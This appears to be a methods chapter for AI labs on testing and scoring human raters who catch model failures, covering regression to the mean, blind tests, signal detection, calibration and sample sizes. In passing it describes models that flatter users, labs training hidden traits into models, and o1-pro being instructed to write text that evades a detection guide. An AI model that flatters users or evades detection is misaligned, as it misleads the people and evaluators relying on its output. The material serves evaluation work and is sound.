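When people take two tests, those with the highest scores on one usually score closer to the average on the other. This is called regression toward the mean. A score is partly skill and partly luck, and the top scorers have usually had good luck. They keep their skill on the next test, but their luck is as likely to be bad as good.

The size of the expected drop depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Reliability is 0 if everyone is guessing and 1 if luck plays no part. The best estimate of a person's true score is

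estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

Suppose raters have an average true accuracy of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On a 40-item test, luck adds a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between raters, which here is 5² / (5² + 7.7²), or about 0.30. A rater who scores 80% therefore has an estimated true accuracy of 60 + 0.30 × 20, or about 66%. This rater is probably better than average, but most of the 20-point lead is luck. On a 400-item test, reliability would be about 0.81, and the same score would imply a true accuracy of about 76%.

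Law and colleagues found much lower reliabilities of 0.15 in Sydney and 0.03 in Germany. The Sydney average was 45.4%, so the best estimate for a student who scored 75% is about 50%. For the German participant who scored 83%, the estimate is about 56.5%, less than one point above that group's average.

A longer test can help because luck tends to even out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much. If a test has reliability r, a version n times as long has reliability

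nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Researchers often want a reliability of at least 0.70. To reach that level, a 12-item test with a reliability of 0.15 would need about 160 items, and an 18-item test with a reliability of 0.03 would need more than 1,300. These estimates assume that the extra items measure the same ability as the original ones, and they depend on the accuracy of the original reliability estimate. When that estimate is close to zero, there may be no ability to measure.

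Labs can't safely assume that a reliability figure from a different kind of test applies to their own. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. People who did well in one session tended to do well in the other when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about whether they had broken a rule. There was no significant relationship between sessions when the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts. Further experiments did not show that the difference was due to the speakers' age, the type of question or whether the deception was natural or staged. A lab would therefore do best to measure reliability with its own transcripts, separately for each kind of failure.

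Regression also affects people with low scores. If a lab trains its worst 20 raters and retests them, their average will probably rise even if the training was useless. If it praises its best 20, their average will probably fall, and a manager may decide that praise made them careless. To find out whether training works, the lab can choose half of the low scorers at random, train only that half, and retest everyone.

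### Testing the top scorers again

A lab looking for exceptional raters needs to record everyone who took the test, including those who dropped out or whose results it discarded. If a vendor says that its ten evaluators all scored above 80%, the lab should ask how many people the vendor tested, how many times each person could try, and whether the vendor used other tests it hasn't mentioned. A person who takes 30 online quizzes and shows the lab only the best result creates the same selection problem. Police forces that test many officers to find super-recognizers also need this information, whereas Joy Milne, a Scottish nurse who said she could smell Parkinson's disease, came forward with a claim that researchers could test directly.

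The lab also has to choose the cutoff before it sees any scores. Otherwise, it can always set the cutoff so that a few people pass and look impressive. It might also switch measures, from overall accuracy to hit rate or to accuracy on one kind of failure, until someone stands out. With 200 guessers and five unrelated measures, there are effectively 1,000 chances for a lucky score.

One response to a large group is to raise the cutoff. This keeps guessers out, but it excludes most skilled people as well. Testing people again on new items works better. The following table compares three rules for a group of 200 guessers and, separately, for a rater whose true accuracy is 70%:

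| Rule | Chance that at least one guesser passes | Chance that the skilled rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 | 81% | 58% |
| 32 of 40 | 2% | 11% |
| 24 of 40, then 120 of 200 new items | 7% | 94% |

Under the last rule, about 27 guessers pass the short test, and the long test eliminates nearly all of them. This better result requires more items and more of the raters' time, but only a small part of the group has to take the long test. The lab could reduce the 7% further by raising the second cutoff slightly, with little effect on the skilled rater's chances.

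The items in the second test have to be new because people may remember the old ones or have discussed them with colleagues. A rater may also have a habit that happened to suit the original set. For instance, someone who distrusts long answers will do well if most of the planted failures are in long answers, and would do well again on the same transcripts. New transcripts of varying lengths would expose the habit. They should otherwise be similar to the originals in difficulty and type of failure, or a lower score could mean only that the second test was harder.

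The lab should estimate the chosen raters' skill from their scores on the second test alone. Averaging the two tests would include some of the luck that got them selected.

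## Blind tests with known answers

A lab that already has a particular person in mind can give them one well-made test instead of searching a crowd. A high score from that person is stronger evidence of skill than the same score from the top performer in a crowd, who is more likely to have been lucky. This method suits raters best, because the lab can decide in advance what material they will see and which answers are right.

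Such a test can be simple. Practitioners of therapeutic touch say they can feel an energy field around the human body, and in 1996 nine-year-old Emily Rosa tested 21 of them for a school science project. According to Relias Media's *Study by Nine-Year-Old Debunks Therapeutic Touch, Stirs Controversy*, she blocked their view with a towel and cardboard, flipped a coin to choose which of their hands to hold her own above, and asked them which it was. They did no better than guessing, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the result.

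### Setting up the test

Suppose a rater says she can tell when a model has slanted an answer to please the user. She and the lab first have to agree on a testable version of this claim, such as "When a user has stated a mistaken view, I can tell more accurately than my colleagues which answers went along with it." They should also agree on how long she gets for each answer, whether she may look things up, and which topics the test covers. Letting her try a few practice items at this stage helps, because she can object to conditions she thinks are unfair before a bad score would make the objection sound like an excuse.

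The lab then needs ground truth that doesn't rest on anyone's impression. For this claim, it could ask the model each question several times, with and without the user's mistaken view. If the model regularly gets the facts right when the user states no view but endorses the mistake when the user states it, those endorsements are failures. Instructing a model to flatter people is quicker, but may produce cruder failures than those that arise on their own. Labs also train hidden traits into models, though that is more useful for testing people who search for failures.

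The lab should pair each failure with a sound answer that is as similar as possible in topic, length and tone. Otherwise, a rater who merely distrusts long answers could seem skilled. The lab can check for this by scoring a crude rule, such as "flag the longer half of the answers", on the same items. If the rule does much better than chance, some items need replacing. The two answers in a pair should also appear far apart or go to different raters, because raters who see them side by side can compare them, which they could not do at work.

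A random number generator should decide the order of the items, and the rater should not know how many are failures. If she knew that 30 items in a set of 60 were failures, she could stop flagging at 30, or use her easy decisions to work out the hard ones.

No one who deals with the rater during the test should know the answers, because people can reveal them by pausing or asking a second question. One person can prepare the items, remove file names and dates that might offer clues, and pass the answer key to someone who has no contact with the rater. The lab can also publish a cryptographic hash of the key, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

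Someone outside the team should do the scoring. This is easy if the rater has to answer yes or no to every item. A few items usually turn out to be faulty, and the scorer should decide which to drop without knowing how the rater answered them.

Before the test, the lab has to fix both the number of items and the pass mark. If the rater needs 11 right answers out of 12, a guesser has a 0.3% chance of passing, but someone who is right 80% of the time has only a 27% chance. With a pass mark of 40 out of 60, the guesser's chance is 0.7% and the skilled rater's is over 99%.

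This rater also claimed to be better than her colleagues, so some of them should take the same test. The lab should also set a separate limit on false alarms, since a raw percentage can hide them.

### Joy Milne and the T-shirts

Researchers in Edinburgh followed much of this procedure when they tested Joy Milne, a retired nurse with an inherited hypersensitivity to smell. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Discovering the smell of Parkinson's*, she noticed a musky odor on her husband about 12 years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease at 45. She later noticed the same smell at meetings for patients. In April 2012, after a public talk by the biologist Tilo Kunath, she asked why nobody was using smell to detect the disease.

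Kunath's colleague Perdita Barran, a chemist, at first suspected that Milne was smelling old age. American Scientist's *On the Scent Trail of Parkinson's Disease* recounts that the team therefore recruited six people with Parkinson's and six healthy people of about the same age. Each wore a T-shirt for 24 hours. Slides by Kunath (2020) show that the researchers then cut each shirt in half, bagged and shuffled the halves, and had Milne score every one. Kunath told Michigan Public (2020) that the shirts had random numbers and that Milne took them out of a box one at a time. Cutting the shirts in half also let the researchers check her consistency, because a guesser will often score two halves of the same shirt differently.

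Milne correctly identified all six patients. She also flagged one of the six healthy volunteers, so she scored 11 out of 12. About eight months later, that volunteer told Kunath that he had been diagnosed with Parkinson's.

The chance that a guesser would get 11 or more right is

(12 + 1) / 2¹² = 13 / 4,096 ≈ 0.3%

This treats every shirt as a coin toss. A stricter calculation takes as given that Milne flagged seven people and finds how often seven random picks would include all six patients. There are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12, and only six of those include every patient, so the chance is about 0.8%. Luck is an unlikely explanation on either calculation. Milne also wasn't selected from a large group of candidates, where a lucky score would be more likely. Scientific American's *One Woman's Ability to Sniff Out Parkinson's Offers Hope to Sufferers* says that about 20 other people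 wrote in to claim the same ability after the BBC reported her story. If all 20 took the same test and guessed, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one would match her score.

The volunteer's later diagnosis is evidence in Milne's favor, because few healthy people receive a Parkinson's diagnosis in any given year. Still, leaving her original score alone and following up all 12 people for the same length of time is cleaner than changing the score to 12 out of 12, because another volunteer, whom she had passed, might also become ill. An AI lab has the same problem when a rater flags an answer that the key lists as sound. The key may be wrong, so someone should recheck that answer along with some other answers listed as sound that the rater didn't flag, without knowing which are which. If they rechecked only the flagged ones, corrections could only raise the rater's score.

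The T-shirt test was small, and accounts of it differ. The Pathologist reported 14 people, eight of them patients, and 92% accuracy for Milne. But 92% fits 11 out of 12 better than 13 out of 14, which would be 93%. It's also unclear how well the researchers hid the answers from themselves. According to a New York Times report excerpted in Little Green Footballs' *The Woman Who Could Smell Parkinson’s*, Kunath oversaw the session, and Milne would say she had found the smell and ask whether he could smell it too. If he knew whose shirt she was holding, his reaction could have helped her.

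A later test was stricter in some ways. *Classification of Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder* (Walton-Doyle, Heim and colleagues, 2025) used skin swabs instead of shirts. The tester had a heightened sense of smell and was presumably Milne, who is one of the paper's authors. She practiced on samples of known origin and then smelled blind samples in front of observers, who did not tell her how many there were of each kind. She correctly distinguished three patients from three healthy people, which someone guessing would do on average once in 64 attempts.

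She also smelled swabs from nine people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's, and classed three of them as having the disease. Two of those three later showed early signs of it, and none of the other six did. Three random picks would include both of those people about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

Some of the best evidence for Milne's claim is independent of her score. The researchers had expected the smell to come from the armpits, but she found it on the collars, which suggested that the source was sebum, an oily substance that skin produces. According to Scientific American's *A Supersmeller Can Detect the Scent of Parkinson’s*, chemists then compared sebum from 79 people with Parkinson's and 71 without it, and identified a set of fatty molecules that seemed specific to the disease. Similarly, if a rater can say what gives a bad answer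 away, colleagues in the lab can look for that clue themselves.

### Super-recognizers in the police

Several police forces have used tests with known answers to find super-recognizers among their staff. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four men from a team of super-recognizers in London. On a hard test of whether two photographs showed the same person, the men averaged 90%, compared with 74% for students. They also did much better than comparison groups on an easier matching test and at telling celebrities from lookalikes in blurred pictures. The force had already chosen these men with a test it did not disclose, but they took new tests for the study. The study's main weakness is its sample of only four people.

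*Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes a full selection process. The New South Wales police in Australia invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests of face memory and face matching, and more than 1,600 completed all three. To qualify, they needed an average score at least 1.7 standard deviations above the published norm. Of the 54 who qualified, 38 came to a laboratory weeks later for ten more tests.

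As a group, these 38 scored about 20 percentage points higher than students on new tests of face memory and matching. They generally scored close to trained forensic facial examiners, although the examiners did better at matching selfies to passport photographs. When each pair of faces appeared for only two seconds, the super-recognizers were more accurate than the examiners. Students may not be an ideal comparison group, because they took part for course credit, while the officers may have tried harder in the hope of joining a specialist unit.

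The advantage was largest for faces and shrank as the task moved away from them. With only the face visible, super-recognizers were 23 points better than students at deciding whether two pictures showed the same person. With only the body visible, they were 13 points better. Three other results show how uneven the skill was:

| Task | Super-recognizers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a face they had studied earlier | 64% | 50% |
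| Remembering whether they had seen it in the same scene | 64% | 63% |
| Remembering and matching houses | 81% | 68% |

Super-recognizers were no better than anyone else at remembering where they had seen a face, and a police force would not have known this from the screening tests.

Individual results were also much less consistent than the group average suggests. In the laboratory, only 10 of the 38 stayed above the original cutoff on both memory and matching. Another 16 did so on just one, and 12 fell below it on both. Regression toward the mean would explain some of this decline. Even so, 36 of the 38 beat the students' average. Stricter selection also helped, as the 11 people who had cleared the cutoff on all three online tests, not just on average, all remained well above the students.

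Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, report on a larger project in Berlin, where the police invited all 17,767 officers to take part in 2021. Only 270 completed all eight tests, three of them standard laboratory tests and five based on authentic police images. The laboratory tests identified 68 of the 270 as super-recognizers.

These 68 did better than the other 202 on all five police tests. Their advantage ranged from 0.42 standard deviations on the easiest test to 1.34 on the hardest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recognizer would beat a randomly chosen officer from the other group about 62% of the time on the easiest test and about 83% on the hardest. The hardest test had only 12 items, so it is better evidence about the groups than about any one officer.

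The laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well with the police images. The researchers trained a computer program to predict from the police test results who had qualified in the laboratory. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramon and Vowels recommend choosing officers for particular tasks by their individual results rather than by the general label.

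The findings need some caution because Ramon helped develop the police tests and advises the Berlin force, and the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. The 270 officers were the most persistent 1.5% of those invited, and the force had excluded people who did badly on all three laboratory tests. Neither this study nor the Australian one measured how super-recognizers performed in their daily work.

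When officers in the Berlin tests had to pick a face from a lineup, the other faces were ones that face recognition software had mistaken for the right person, so the test rewarded people who avoided the software's errors. An AI lab could similarly test a rater who claims to see what automated checks miss, using failures that the checks passed and sound answers that they wrongly flagged.

### People who recognize AI-written text

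Research on detecting AI-written text comes closer to a rater's work, because the material is a language model's output. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, had people judge 300 English articles in five batches of 60. Half the articles in each batch came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote a counterpart to each of these, given its title, its subtitle and a target length. The readers saw the articles in random order, without titles, and did not know about the pairing. The researchers did not tell them which answers were right.

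The matching was good but not perfect. In the third batch, for example, the AI articles averaged 655 words and the human ones 778, but in the fourth and fifth batches the AI articles were longer. Anyone who relied on length would therefore have made mistakes when the pattern reversed.

The study began with five people. Four of them rarely used AI or did not use it for writing, and they did little better than guessing, catching about 57% of the AI articles but also flagging about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5, close to the 4.4 that the experts later reported. The fifth person edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right.

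The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten frequent users of AI who had experience editing its output and a professional background in writing or editing. Candidates had to get at least four of five difficult items right, then at least 54 of 60 on the full first batch. Five passed the short test, and four of them passed the long one. These four and the original editor became the study's five experts.

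The researchers thus chose people to test by background and kept those who scored well. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the scores, since a guesser's chance of getting 54 out of 60 is less than one in a billion. But only the four later batches test the chosen experts on articles that weren't used to select them. On those 240 articles, the experts' majority vote was right 239 times. Over all 300, it missed one AI article and never flagged a human one.

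Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, even though they had the same kind of experience. Most failed on the five difficult items, so some may have been reasonably good. Still, hiring all ten based on their resumes would have produced a much weaker group. One of the four people who scored near chance used AI every day, but not for writing, so frequent use alone was not enough.

### How one expert lost the skill

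The later batches were harder. Batch two used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and batch three used paraphrased articles. Batch four came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released while the study was under way. For the fifth batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guide, and instructed o1-pro to write articles that avoided everything in it. The table gives the share of AI articles that each person or program caught:

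| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Annotator 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Annotator 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Annotator 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Annotator 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Experts' majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
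| Pangram, best version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4o with the experts' guide | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 3% |

Annotator 3 was an excellent detector on the first three batches, but then caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones. The annotator's written explanations show a growing tendency to treat contractions, slang and other informal language as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. Annotator 2, who had never used Claude, had a milder version of the same problem. This annotator relied heavily on words that AI overuses, and on the Claude batch caught fewer AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

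A lab might not have noticed Annotator 3's collapse. The group's vote on the disguised articles was perfect because four other people still caught nearly all of them. Annotator 3's false-alarm rate also stayed low, at 2% overall, so anyone who checked only the articles this expert flagged would have seen few mistakes. The lab would have had to plant known AI articles from the new model to find out that this person's "human" verdicts were no longer informative.

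The group did well partly because its members noticed different things. One had spotted that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while others paid more attention to quotations, grammar or the flow of the argument. A panel whose members all relied on informal language as a cue would have failed on o1-pro's text.

### Comparison with software

Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well as the panel. Its best version caught 149 of the 150 AI articles, the same number as the experts' vote and more than any single expert, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 150 human ones. The other detectors did worse. GPTZero, for example, caught 85% overall and less than half of the disguised articles.

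Russell and colleagues also gave the experts' guide to language models. With the guide and an instruction to explain its reasoning, GPT-4o did much worse than the panel, catching 78% of the AI articles overall and wrongly flagging 11% of the human ones. Almost all of its misses were in the disguised batch, which o1-pro had written specifically to avoid the clues in the guide. On the first four batches, GPT-4o caught 97%, about as many as the best experts, but it had far more false alarms than the experts' vote.

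The guide seems to have added little. When the researchers added it to a plain prompt, GPT-4o's hit rate rose from 71% to 76% and its false-alarm rate from 7% to 9%, which may only reflect a greater tendency to flag articles. With the guide, o1 caught 13% of o1-pro's undisguised articles, down from 40% without it. Either the experts could not put everything they noticed into words, or these models could not apply what the experts wrote.

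That comparison is now out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the newest models need no guide. The team includes all three researchers from the earlier study. With a plain prompt, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same as the current version of Pangram. Of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One team member works for Pangram's maker, though the results hardly favor its product. The study compared the models with trained detectors, not with people, so it doesn't show how the five experts would do today. But an expert who beat a prompted model in early 2025 can't assume they still would. Models can also be much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also competitive with Pangram, costs about 2.7 cents per text, while the experts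 were paid about $2.82 per article.

Later tests of human readers have had mixed results. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one well-informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, some written by people and some by Claude, and correctly identified 108. The reader mistook six AI texts for human and six human texts for AI. This accuracy is in line with that of the earlier experts, but it comes from only one person. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes several studies in which professionals did poorly. In one, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice. Expertise in a subject evidently does not guarantee skill at recognizing AI writing about it.

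Recognizing AI prose is also a different skill from spotting misbehavior. A rater already knows that a model wrote the answer and has to judge whether it is honest, safe and correct. Noticing the word "testament" or lists of three does not help with that, because they can appear in sound answers as easily as in bad ones. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy because it seemed to matter little to their experts' decisions. A person could therefore be excellent at recognizing AI prose but only average at noticing that a model has misled someone.

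A lab could still reuse the design with few changes. It would replace each human article with a sound answer from the model and each AI article with a failed answer to the same question. It would also need to repeat the test with new items whenever it adopts a new model. Annotator 3's last good score came one batch before the collapse, so even a recent result may not apply to the next release.

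## Scoring accuracy and calibration

The rater in the first example judged 950 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly, or 95%. Someone who flagged nothing would also have scored 95%, because the rater's 20 correct flags added as many right answers as the 20 false alarms removed.

Percent correct also depends on the mix of cases. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn that comparing accuracy on samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. They write about medical prediction software, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Percent correct also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, although a false alarm may take ten minutes of a colleague's time and a missed failure may reach millions of users.

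### Separating discrimination from threshold

Suppose an evaluator takes a blind test with 50 failures and 50 sound answers. She flags 40 of the failures and 5 of the sound answers, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%.

Part of that hit rate may come from a low threshold rather than skill. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, it assumes that each case gives the evaluator some amount of suspicion and that she flags it if the suspicion exceeds her threshold. Failures arouse more suspicion on average than sound cases, but the two ranges overlap. Her discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

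d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For this evaluator, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0.

The table shows what would happen if she kept the same discrimination but changed her threshold:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Percent correct if half the cases are bad | Percent correct if 1% are bad |
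|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 42% | 1% | 70% | 98% |
| Her usual one | 80% | 10% | 85% | 90% |
| Lax | 95% | 30% | 82% | 70% |
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | 50% | 99% |

The first three rows all have a d′ of 2.1. Her usual threshold gives the highest percent correct on the balanced test, but when failures are rare, she would score higher by flagging nothing.

Confusing skill with threshold has caused trouble in medicine. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of a radiologists' society pointed out that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. This was puzzling until researchers found that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to report a problem. Radiologists were then told to examine all images with a lax threshold first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict threshold.

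A poor threshold can also lower the accuracy of an evaluator who discriminates very well. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 AI models with 1,667 adults. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI-made portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake. Its average accuracy on real and fake portraits was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.5% scored by adults in their twenties, even though its d′ was 3.4 and theirs was about 2.4. A lab with a human evaluator like this could ask her to be less suspicious, which is much easier than improving someone's discrimination.

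Training may improve discrimination or just make people readier to flag, and d′, a measure of discrimination, helps to tell which. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) trained analysts with 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could easily have taught them to answer "AI" more often. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while their threshold did not change significantly, so most of the improvement probably came from better discrimination.

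Scores from different tests are hard to compare, because d′ also depends on how difficult the items are. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people trying to tell AI replies from human ones had a d′ between 1.1 and 1.4, and those who said they used chatbots more did no better. These scores don't mean they were worse judges than the adults who looked at portraits.

The formula also gives no usable score if someone catches every failure or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. The result then depends heavily on the length of the test. A perfect score on 20 failures and 20 sound cases gives a d′ of 4.0, while a perfect score on 200 of each gives 5.6.

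### The ROC curve

A lab can learn more by asking the evaluator to rate suspicion from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. It can then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates as if the evaluator had flagged only the 5s, then the 4s and 5s, and so on. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A five-point scale gives four points on the curve, and the first three rows of the table above are three points on this evaluator's curve.

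The area under the ROC curve is the probability that an evaluator will be more suspicious of a randomly chosen failure than of a randomly chosen sound case. It is 0.5 for an evaluator who guesses and 1 for a perfect evaluator. With a d′ of 2.1, the area is about 0.93.

That conversion assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for failures and sound cases. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful and that only ratings can test it. It would fail, for example, if some failures were blatant and others very subtle. Her d′ would then change with her threshold, and the area calculated from her ratings would be a better measure.

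### What a flag is worth

The evaluator flags 80% of failures and 10% of sound cases, so a failure is eight times as likely to be flagged as a sound case. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. A lab multiplies the odds of failure before the flag by 8 to get the odds that a flagged case is a failure.

On the balanced test, her flag raises the odds of a failure from 1:1 to 8:1, so 89% of her flags are right. If only 1% of cases are failures, her flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, so about 7.5% of her flags are right. In 10,000 such cases, she would catch 80 of the 100 failures and raise 990 false alarms. Anyone weighing one of her flags in a launch decision needs to know how common failures are among the cases she reviews.

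If she used a stricter threshold and flagged only 1% of sound cases, her likelihood ratio would be 42 and about 30% of her flags would be right, but she would miss 58% of the failures.

Her passes also have a likelihood ratio, which is 0.22 because she passes 20% of failures and 90% of sound cases. On the balanced test, a case she passes still has an 18% chance of being a failure. When only 1% of cases are failures, that chance falls to about 0.2%, mostly because it was only 1% before she judged the case.

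A lab that knows her error rates can also estimate the base rate from how often she flags. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI red-teaming, gives the formula:

share flagged = hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

If she flags 13.5% of a model's answers, the lab can solve for the base rate and get 5%. But according to the chapter, a judge's error rates can differ between models, for instance because one model's writing is more confusing. Suppose her false-alarm rate rises to 15% on a new model that also fails 5% of the time. She will flag about 18% of its answers, and the lab will wrongly conclude that the new model fails almost 12% of the time.

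### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between an evaluator's stated probabilities and how often failures actually occur. Of all the cases to which a well-calibrated evaluator gives an 80% chance of failure, about 80% are failures. The ROC curve does not measure calibration. An evaluator who gave every failure a 99% chance of being bad and every sound case a 90% chance would have a perfect area of 1 under the curve, but anyone who took her numbers literally would expect about 90% of the sound cases to be failures.

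The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. For each case, the lab takes the evaluator's stated probability of failure, subtracts 1 if the case was a failure or 0 if it was sound, and squares the result. The score is the average over all cases, so lower is better. Some researchers double it. An evaluator gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, so she has no incentive to exaggerate.

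The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the lab groups the cases by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual share of failures. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of failures and the base rate, so it is high when she separates likely failures from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate), which depends only on the test.

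Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of failure at 89% for every case she flags on the balanced test and 18% for every case she passes. These match the actual failure rates, so her calibration error is zero. Her resolution is about 0.124 and the uncertainty is 0.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.126. If she were overconfident and said 99% and 5% instead, her calibration error would be about 0.014 and her score would worsen to 0.140.

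Suppose a colleague gives a 50% chance of failure for every case. Half the cases are failures, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his answers don't help anyone tell which cases are failures. His resolution is zero and his Brier score is 0.25. Flores and colleagues make the same point about weather forecasts that always give the long-run average.

Rare failures make him look much better. If 1% of cases are bad and he always says 1%, his Brier score is 0.0099:

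| | Half the cases are bad | 1% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague who always states the base rate | 0.250 | 0.0099 |
| Evaluator, with probabilities suited to the base rate | 0.126 | 0.0094 |
| Evaluator, with probabilities learned on the balanced test | 0.126 | 0.109 |

When failures are rare, a skilled evaluator's Brier score is only 0.0005 better than that of a colleague who always states the base rate. A lab should therefore compare an evaluator's Brier score with that baseline, and never with scores from a test that has a different mix of cases.

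### Adjusting for rare failures

In the last row of the table, the evaluator gives the same probabilities in ordinary work as she did in the test. She still puts the chance of failure at 89% when she flags a case, although only 7.5% of the cases she flags are now failures. Her score is eleven times worse than the score of the colleague who examines nothing.

The lab can correct her numbers if it knows both base rates. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, use this formula to adapt predictions of antibiotic resistance to hospitals where resistance is more or less common:

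logit(new probability) = logit(stated probability) − logit(test base rate) + logit(new base rate)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. For an evaluator trained on a balanced test, the formula multiplies her stated odds by the odds that a case is bad in the new setting. If 1% of cases there are bad, a stated probability of 89% becomes 7.5%, and 99% becomes 50%. In one controlled comparison by Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, the adjustment cut the typical gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.20 to 0.06. It did not affect discrimination, because it leaves the cases in the same order.

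The new base rate is often uncertain. If it is 0.5%, about 4% of the evaluator's flags will be right, and if it is 2%, about 14% will be. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a way to fit the correction using a small sample of cases with known answers from the new setting. The researchers shift all the log-odds by the same amount until the average prediction matches the share of bad cases in the sample, then test the result on other cases. When failures are rare, the sample can't be very small, since at a 1% base rate 300 cases would contain only about three failures.

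The formula also assumes that the failures are the same in both settings and that only their frequency differs. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that the formula failed to improve calibration for software trained on artificial examples of a rare category, because these differed from the real ones. Crude planted failures could cause the same problem by inflating the evaluator's hit rate, which no adjustment for the base rate can correct. The evaluator may also become less attentive when failures are rare.

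An adjustment also can't create discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested software that classifies the risk of mass shootings. Even when the correction used the true base rates for one data source, the software identified none of the cases in the highest-risk group because it couldn't tell them from the rest.

This difference matters when choosing evaluators, because a lab can repair poor calibration by correcting an evaluator's numbers or by training her. In training, she could work through blocks of 50 cases and, after each block, see a table comparing her stated probabilities with the results. The lab would then test her without feedback on new cases, with the same base rate of failures she will meet at work. It should also compare her d′ before and after training, since she might learn to state more cautious numbers without getting better at spotting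 failures.

### How many items a test needs

The evaluator caught 40 of 50 failures, so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89% (95% Wilson interval). Testing her on four times as many failures would make the interval roughly half as wide, about 74% to 85% if she caught 160 of 200. Her d′ of 2.1 is similarly imprecise, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.7. If another evaluator took an equally long test, their d′ scores would have to differ by about 0.9 before the lab could be confident that the two evaluators really differ, or by somewhat less if both judged the same items.

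Measuring false alarms takes even more items, because a small difference in a low false-alarm rate can greatly change the share of flags that are right. Suppose another evaluator also catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms in 300 sound cases. Someone with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of doing that (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the lab can rule out rates much above 1% but not 1% itself. If 1% of cases are failures, about 45% of her flags will be right if her false-alarm rate is 1%, and 89% if it is 0.1%, but a test with 300 sound cases can't distinguish between those two rates.

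Testing calibration also takes many cases. If an evaluator says she is 80% confident in 50 cases and is right in 40, the interval for her true accuracy at that confidence level is again 67% to 89%, so she might be noticeably overconfident or underconfident. Checking ten levels of confidence this precisely would take 500 cases.

Luck also has a large effect on Brier scores. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, their Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before equal skill starts to look implausible. All these figures assume that the items are independent. If the 50 failures are ten versions each of five prompts, the test may be little more informative than one with five failures.

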